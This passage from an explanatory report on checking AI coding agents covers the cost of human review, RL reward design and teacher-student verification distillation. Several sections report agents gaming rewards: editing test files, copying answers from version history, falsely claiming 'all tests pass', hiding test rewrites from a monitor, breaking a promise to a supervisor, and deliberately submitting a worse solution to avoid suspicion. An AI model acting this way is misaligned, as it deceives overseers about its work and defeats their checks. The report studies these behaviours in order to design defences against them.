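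Thirty of the tasks are small and easy to reverse, such as changing the text on a button. The other ten, including permissions and the invoice database, are foundational, meaning that later work will use their code or data. The team has to look beyond the next task to identify them. In BOBA-Bench, 73% of requests after the first used a function, class or module that an earlier request had introduced, but only 29% used one from the request immediately before.

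An error in a small task takes one hour to fix, while an error in a foundational task takes eight and also affects the ten later tasks that build on it. Each later task has an extra 15% chance of failing, which is within the range that Cuadron and Gupta measured for the next request, and each failure adds four hours of work. The expected extra work is 10 × 0.15 × 4 = 6 hours, which brings the total for the foundational error to 14 hours.

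If a person's check catches 80% of errors, the average time it saves is the chance of an error × 0.8 × the time the error would waste.

| | Small task | Foundational task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 30 | 10 |
| Chance of an error | 5% | 10% |
| Cost of an error | 1 hour | 14 hours |
| Time to check one task | 10 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Average time saved by one check | 2.4 minutes | 67 minutes |

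Checking all 40 tasks would take twelve and a half hours, so the team has to leave some out. It could start with the small tasks, start with the foundational ones, or check the same share of each group.

| Plan | Small tasks checked | Foundational tasks checked | Average time saved per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tasks first | 30 | 6 | 7.9 hours |
| 80% of each | 24 | 8 | 9.9 hours |
| Foundational tasks first | 15 | 10 | 11.8 hours |

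The third plan is the best. Its checks of small tasks take ten minutes each and save an average of only 2.4, but they test whether the assumed 5% error rate is right. For that reason, the team should pick the 15 small tasks it checks each month at random. After four months it will have checked 60, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error if the rate really is 5%. A much higher rate would show up within the first month. If a foundational task fails its check, the team should tell the agent which case failed and then repeat the whole check, which takes as long as four or five small-task checks.

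The answer depends on the estimates. If foundational tasks had errors less than about 6.7% of the time, checking one would take more time than it saved. The team might still check permissions, because showing a customer's invoices to a stranger does harm that the hours don't measure.

The team also has to check foundational tasks before the next task begins. If it waits until the ten later tasks are finished, the six hours of extra failures have already occurred. The check can then save at most the original eight hours, or 38 minutes on average, which is less than the 45 minutes it takes.

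## Training agents to check their own work

Developers can use reinforcement learning (RL) to change a model, whereas rejecting a deployed agent's work leaves the model unchanged. In a common form of RL, the model attempts each task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make attempts with above-average scores more likely. If attempts at invoice tasks tend to score higher when they include a permission test, the model will run such tests more often, so what it learns about checking depends on what the score measures.

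### Four rewards for the same task

Suppose the invoice agent makes four attempts in training. Two produce correct code, and the other two let users export their colleagues' invoices. The agent can see tests for the first three requirements, while the hidden tests cover all eight. The table shows what each attempt would earn from the hidden tests, from the visible tests, from a grader that reads only the closing message and approves if the agent claims full success, and from a count of the requirements the agent tested.

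| Attempt | Hidden tests | Visible tests | Approval of the report | Requirements tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right code, all eight requirements tested, accurate report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8/8 |
| Right code, three tested, report claims all eight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/8 |
| Wrong code, three tested, report claims all eight | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/8 |
| Wrong code, all eight tested, report admits the permission failure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8/8 |

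When an agent is rewarded for passing hidden tests, thin checking lowers its reward only if an error gets through. Suppose passing earns a reward of 1, and thorough checking raises the chance of passing from 60% to 75% on hard tasks and from 98% to 99% on easy ones. Thorough checking then adds an average of 0.15 to the reward on hard tasks but only 0.01 on easy ones. On the easy tasks, even a small penalty for long sessions would train the agent to skip it. A false report doesn't lower the reward at all, because the tests don't cover the report.

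A reward for passing visible tests gives the agent a reason to run those tests but no reason to check anything else. It doesn't penalize false reports either.

Approval of the report is the worst of the four, because the false reports are rewarded as much as the accurate one and the honest report of failure gets no reward. A grader that compared the report with the transcript could penalize both false reports, and if it also had the list of requirements, it could penalize inadequate checking. It would still make mistakes, since even FaithDetector missed 13% of unfaithful claims.

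Counting the requirements tested penalizes thin checking directly but ignores the report. It also can't tell a good test from a useless one.

Developers can combine rewards. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose rule-based reward has three tiers: success at the task, disciplined working behavior, and partial progress in failed attempts. An attempt that passes only some of the tests still earns some reward, so the model can learn from tasks it can't yet finish. If the invoice agent's reward combined the hidden tests with a comparison of its report and transcript, the first attempt would score highest and the third lowest.

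An agent can learn the wrong way to pass even hidden tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that found a published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair and built their patch from it. The patch may well be correct, but the training has rewarded searching for an answer instead of diagnosing the bug and checking the fix. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that a test-based reward depends only on the final state of the code.

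*LEGO-RL* (2026) reports how often agents took several such shortcuts before its developers added defenses. Agents read the project's version history, which can contain the answer, in 4.6 to 20.5% of cases, and edited test files in 2.4 to 19.4%. The developers now withhold the tests until grading, undo any edits to test files, and collapse the history into a single entry. They also found that in 2.5% of cases the grader itself applied the reference fix, so the reward no longer depended on the agent's work.

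### Models that side with the grader

An agent that has learned to do whatever its grader rewards will check its work thoroughly if it expects the grader to reward that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training makes models more sensitive to what they expect a grader to reward. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of an RL run that included no safety training.

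Asking a model what it would do for a grader is unreliable, because it may recognize the question as a test. The researchers instead changed what the model believed by training one copy on thousands of generated articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If both copies follow the grader, they write different styles of code, and the size of the difference measures how strongly the model favors the grader's preference over the users'.

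Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew between the early and late versions, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The difference changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other.

The researchers then replaced code style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete the task.

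| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. But its good behavior depended much more on the grader than the early version's did, so a developer who saw only the 9% would have been misled.

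This result may not generalize far. The grader's influence on code style increased less, and less consistently, on ordinary agentic programming exercises, the evaluation closest to a coding agent's daily work. Later versions might also have absorbed the documents better, although the researchers examined this and other explanations and none accounted for the change. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect.

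Neither experiment measured which checks an agent chooses, but the same method could. One copy of a model would learn that its grader reads only the closing message, and another would learn that its grader compares the message with the transcript. If the second copy tested more of the invoice requirements on the same task, that would be much more direct evidence that the expected grader influences the choice of checks.

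### Why such habits spread

Training can also spread a habit that no grader rewards, if the habit tends to appear in successful attempts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes between generations. For example, if female birds choose healthy mates and healthy males have long tails, long tails can spread even if they don't help the birds survive.

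Let *s* measure the habit in an attempt, and let *w* be the attempt's probability after an update divided by its probability before. For a habit that is visible in the output, the average level changes by the covariance of the two:

Δ*T* = Cov(*w*, *s*).

For a habit that is either present or absent, with share *p* of attempts showing it, this becomes

Δ*T* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*w*₁ − *w*₀),

where *w*₁ and *w*₀ are the average values of *w* for attempts with and without the habit. Suppose half of the invoice attempts include a permission test, and an update makes those attempts 4% more likely and the others 4% less likely. The share that includes the test rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.02, from 50% to 52%.

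Training can reinforce a confident closing message in the same way. If attempts with correct code usually end with "all tests pass", a reward from hidden tests will make that sentence more common, even though no grader reads it. The model may then write it in sessions where it ran no tests.

Soubki and colleagues showed the effect in an artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality. A trait that the reward didn't measure increased when it was positively correlated with quality and decreased when it was negatively correlated. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model.

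That match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the equation is true by definition and *w* comes from the model after the update. The experiment shows that developers can estimate the change accurately from samples, but it doesn't show that they can forecast the change before training.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework intended to measure which training pressures make a trait more common so that developers can address the cause. Developers might use it to estimate how much an agent's checking habits come from repairs that earned reward and how much from confident messages that pleased a grader. The framework concerns traits in general, so it doesn't establish that either has changed how agents check their work.

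One possible reason models side with graders is that working out what the grader wants can help on any task, whereas a habit of testing permissions helps only on tasks with permissions. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes such reward-seeking more likely to win out. Greater variety can also compensate if reward-seeking starts out rarer, with each tenfold drop in its starting probability requiring variety to increase by about the same factor. This is a hypothesis from a simplified model, but it suggests that adding many more kinds of task won't necessarily produce more careful checking.

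The Price equation also implies that a habit can't spread if no attempt shows it, because the change is zero when *p* is zero. An agent that never tests permissions won't learn to do so from its own attempts, however well the developer designs the reward, so it needs an example from somewhere else.

### Learning from a stronger model's checks

The agents that Luo and colleagues studied nearly always checked their work but often missed or failed to repair its errors. Luo and colleagues therefore developed a training method called Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD), in which a stronger model, the teacher, demonstrates checking on the work of a weaker one, the student:

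1. The student works on a task until it has a complete candidate, which may be right or wrong.
2. The teacher takes over with the same session history and the same files. A temporary instruction tells it to check the candidate, repair any defect and check again.
3. The benchmark's evaluator scores the final result, and the researchers discard the session if it fails.
4. They remove the temporary instruction, so that the student learns to check without it.
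5. They train the student to reproduce the teacher's part of the session. The student's own part remains as context, but the student does not learn to repeat it.

The training minimizes

−Σ log π(*aₜ* | task, session so far),

where *aₜ* is the teacher's action at step *t*, π is the probability the student gives that action, and the sum starts at the handover. The more probable the student finds the teacher's actions, the lower this value is.

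An alternative is to have the teacher do the whole task and train the student on all of it. But the student then sees the teacher check the teacher's own candidates, whose mistakes may differ from those the student will have to find. Luo and colleagues compared the two methods with GLM-5.2 as the teacher, training each student on about 7,500 examples from the same tasks.

| Student | Training | TerminalBench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
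|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 26.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Whole teacher sessions | 27.7% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SCVD | 36.3% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 46.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Whole teacher sessions | 55.1% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SCVD | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None | 38.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Whole teacher sessions | 45.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SCVD | 49.8% | 70.0% |

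On TerminalBench 2.1, SCVD raised the original models' scores by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points and beat whole-session copying by 4.49 to 8.61 points. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks differ in kind from those in the training data, copying whole sessions lowered scores considerably, while SCVD mostly avoided the drop.

Better checking accounts for only part of these gains. On average, SCVD raised the share of correct first candidates by 5.5 points and the net improvement after the first candidate by 7.2. Subtracting the corresponding figures for whole-session copying shows that about 4.1 points of SCVD's 7.1-point average advantage came from better first candidates and 3.0 from what happened afterwards. The better first candidates are surprising because the student never trained on writing them. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check may influence earlier decisions, but leave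 the explanation open. The 7.2-point gain combines finding errors with repairing them, so it doesn't show that the student's checks catch more errors.

The researchers trained the 9B student on sessions that began with candidates from different models to test whether the candidate's source matters. The student scored 33.3% after training with its own candidates, 31.5% and 31.8% with those from the other two Qwen models, and 29.2% with the teacher's. Scores varied by up to five points between runs, so these results support the method's rationale only weakly.

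Another weakness is that the filter in step 3 passes a session in which the teacher barely checked the student's candidate, as long as the candidate was already right. The teacher's closing message then becomes part of what the student learns from, even if it is inaccurate. A developer could also discard sessions in which the teacher left a requirement untested or made a claim that the transcript doesn't support. Luo and colleagues consider it an open problem to teach agents to build checks that provide strong evidence.

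Developers can train a separate verifier in much the same way. *Mid-Harness* (2026) used a stronger verifier to train a model that chooses among an agent's proposed actions. The two made the same choice in 38.5% of cases before training and 57.8% after. After training, agreement was 68.1% in the first four turns but 54.1% in turns 17 to 32, when an agent is more likely to be checking finished work. Agreement with a stronger verifier also doesn't guarantee that the choice is right.

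RL can also train checking directly. Luo and colleagues cite SCoRe and S²R, two methods published in 2025 that reward a model for checking and revising its answers over several turns.

### Paying for honest admissions

Penalizing false reports can teach an agent to make them harder to detect. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) simulates a developer who discovers that a coding agent sometimes rewrites the tests so that its code passes. Some of the training tasks have no honest solution. If the developer withholds the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating, concealed cheating spreads on those tasks, because honest work on them earns nothing. In one simulation with 30% of tasks unsolvable, honest work became nearly universal before concealment took over. A developer who audited only early in that run would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

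Concealment no longer has an advantage if the tasks are repaired so that no form of cheating earns a reward. Another option in the simulation is to keep the penalty and also reward the agent for honestly reporting that it could not do the task.

The size of that reward matters. Suppose a solved task earns 1 and honest work on a solvable task takes effort worth 0.2, for a net gain of 0.8. Suppose also that concealed cheating takes no effort and escapes the monitor 60% of the time, so it earns 0.6 on average. Let *r* be the reward for reporting failure. The agent then does best by reporting unsolvable tasks and working honestly on the rest only if

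0.6 < *r* < 0.8.

If *r*, the reward for admitting failure, is too low, the agent gets more reward by cheating on unsolvable tasks. If it is too high, the agent gets more by declaring solvable tasks impossible. If cheating went undetected 90% of the time, no value of *r* would prevent both, and the developer would have to improve the monitor or find out independently which tasks are impossible.

The invoice agent's reward for admitting that it did not test permissions needs similar limits. It should be higher than the average reward for falsely reporting "all tests pass", but lower than the reward for running the test. If the admission earned as much as the test, the agent would learn to admit that it hadn't checked its work instead of checking it.

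Broader training for honesty might also improve agents' reports on their work. OpenAI used RL on realistic conversations in health, law, engineering and other fields to train several traits, including honesty and the ability to explain its thinking, and found evidence that the benefits extend beyond the training situations. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the core results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough for the newer models and that those models had less room to improve. Both projects trained on general scenarios instead of coding sessions, so it would take a separate test to show whether such a model would admit that it hadn't opened a file or tested a requirement.

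### Checks made for show

A developer who rewards checking has to decide how to measure it, and the agent may learn to satisfy the measure without checking what matters. If every passing test earns a point, the invoice agent can write 50 tests of the column order without testing permissions. If the reward counts requirements with at least one test, the agent can get credit for permissions by writing a test that always passes.

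The evidence that trained agents would do this is indirect. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an example, a version of o3 found a hidden grading script that looked for a certain piece of code, and added that code to a program that didn't need it. Writing a test only for a grader to count would be the same kind of behavior. They also cite Anthropic's account of a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Both are individual cases, and neither involved a reward for checking.

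Rewarding the number of checks could also discourage good work. After SCVD training, students solved more tasks overall, and they used 1.5 to 17.1% fewer commands than before on tasks they could solve with every method. They wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text but in fewer rounds, so the total cost was slightly to moderately lower. Not every command is a check, but rewarding more checks might have led the students to run more commands instead.

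A better measure is whether the agent's tests can tell right work from wrong work. For the invoices, the developer could prepare one correct export and four faulty ones:

- One includes a colleague's invoices.
- One splits names at commas.
- One swaps the day and month.
- One fails on an empty date range.

After the agent finishes, the developer runs its tests on all five versions. The agent earns 0.25 for each faulty version that its tests reject, but nothing if they also reject the correct one. It would get nothing for fifty column tests but 0.25 for a single good permission test. The task must specify names and inputs so that the same tests can run on every version. The developer also has to keep changing the faults, or the agent may learn to test only for the four it has seen.

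The developer should keep the faulty versions where the agent can't read them. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR found during an evaluation that GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

*MiMo-V2.6* also guards against shortcuts by screening tasks for exploits before training and auditing the agent's behavior throughout. It turns early cases of cheating into training examples in which the reasoning shows the original mistake and then explicitly corrects it. *The Verification Horizon* likewise warns that closing known loopholes beforehand is not enough, because a more capable agent may discover ones nobody anticipated.

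Soubki and colleagues recommend monitoring traits that the reward does not target. To apply this to checking, the developer could have people fill in the table of requirements for a random sample of sessions at each stage of training, and never use the results as a reward. If the agent's score for checking rises while the number of properly tested requirements stays the same, the agent is probably learning to produce checks that look good without testing more of the requirements.
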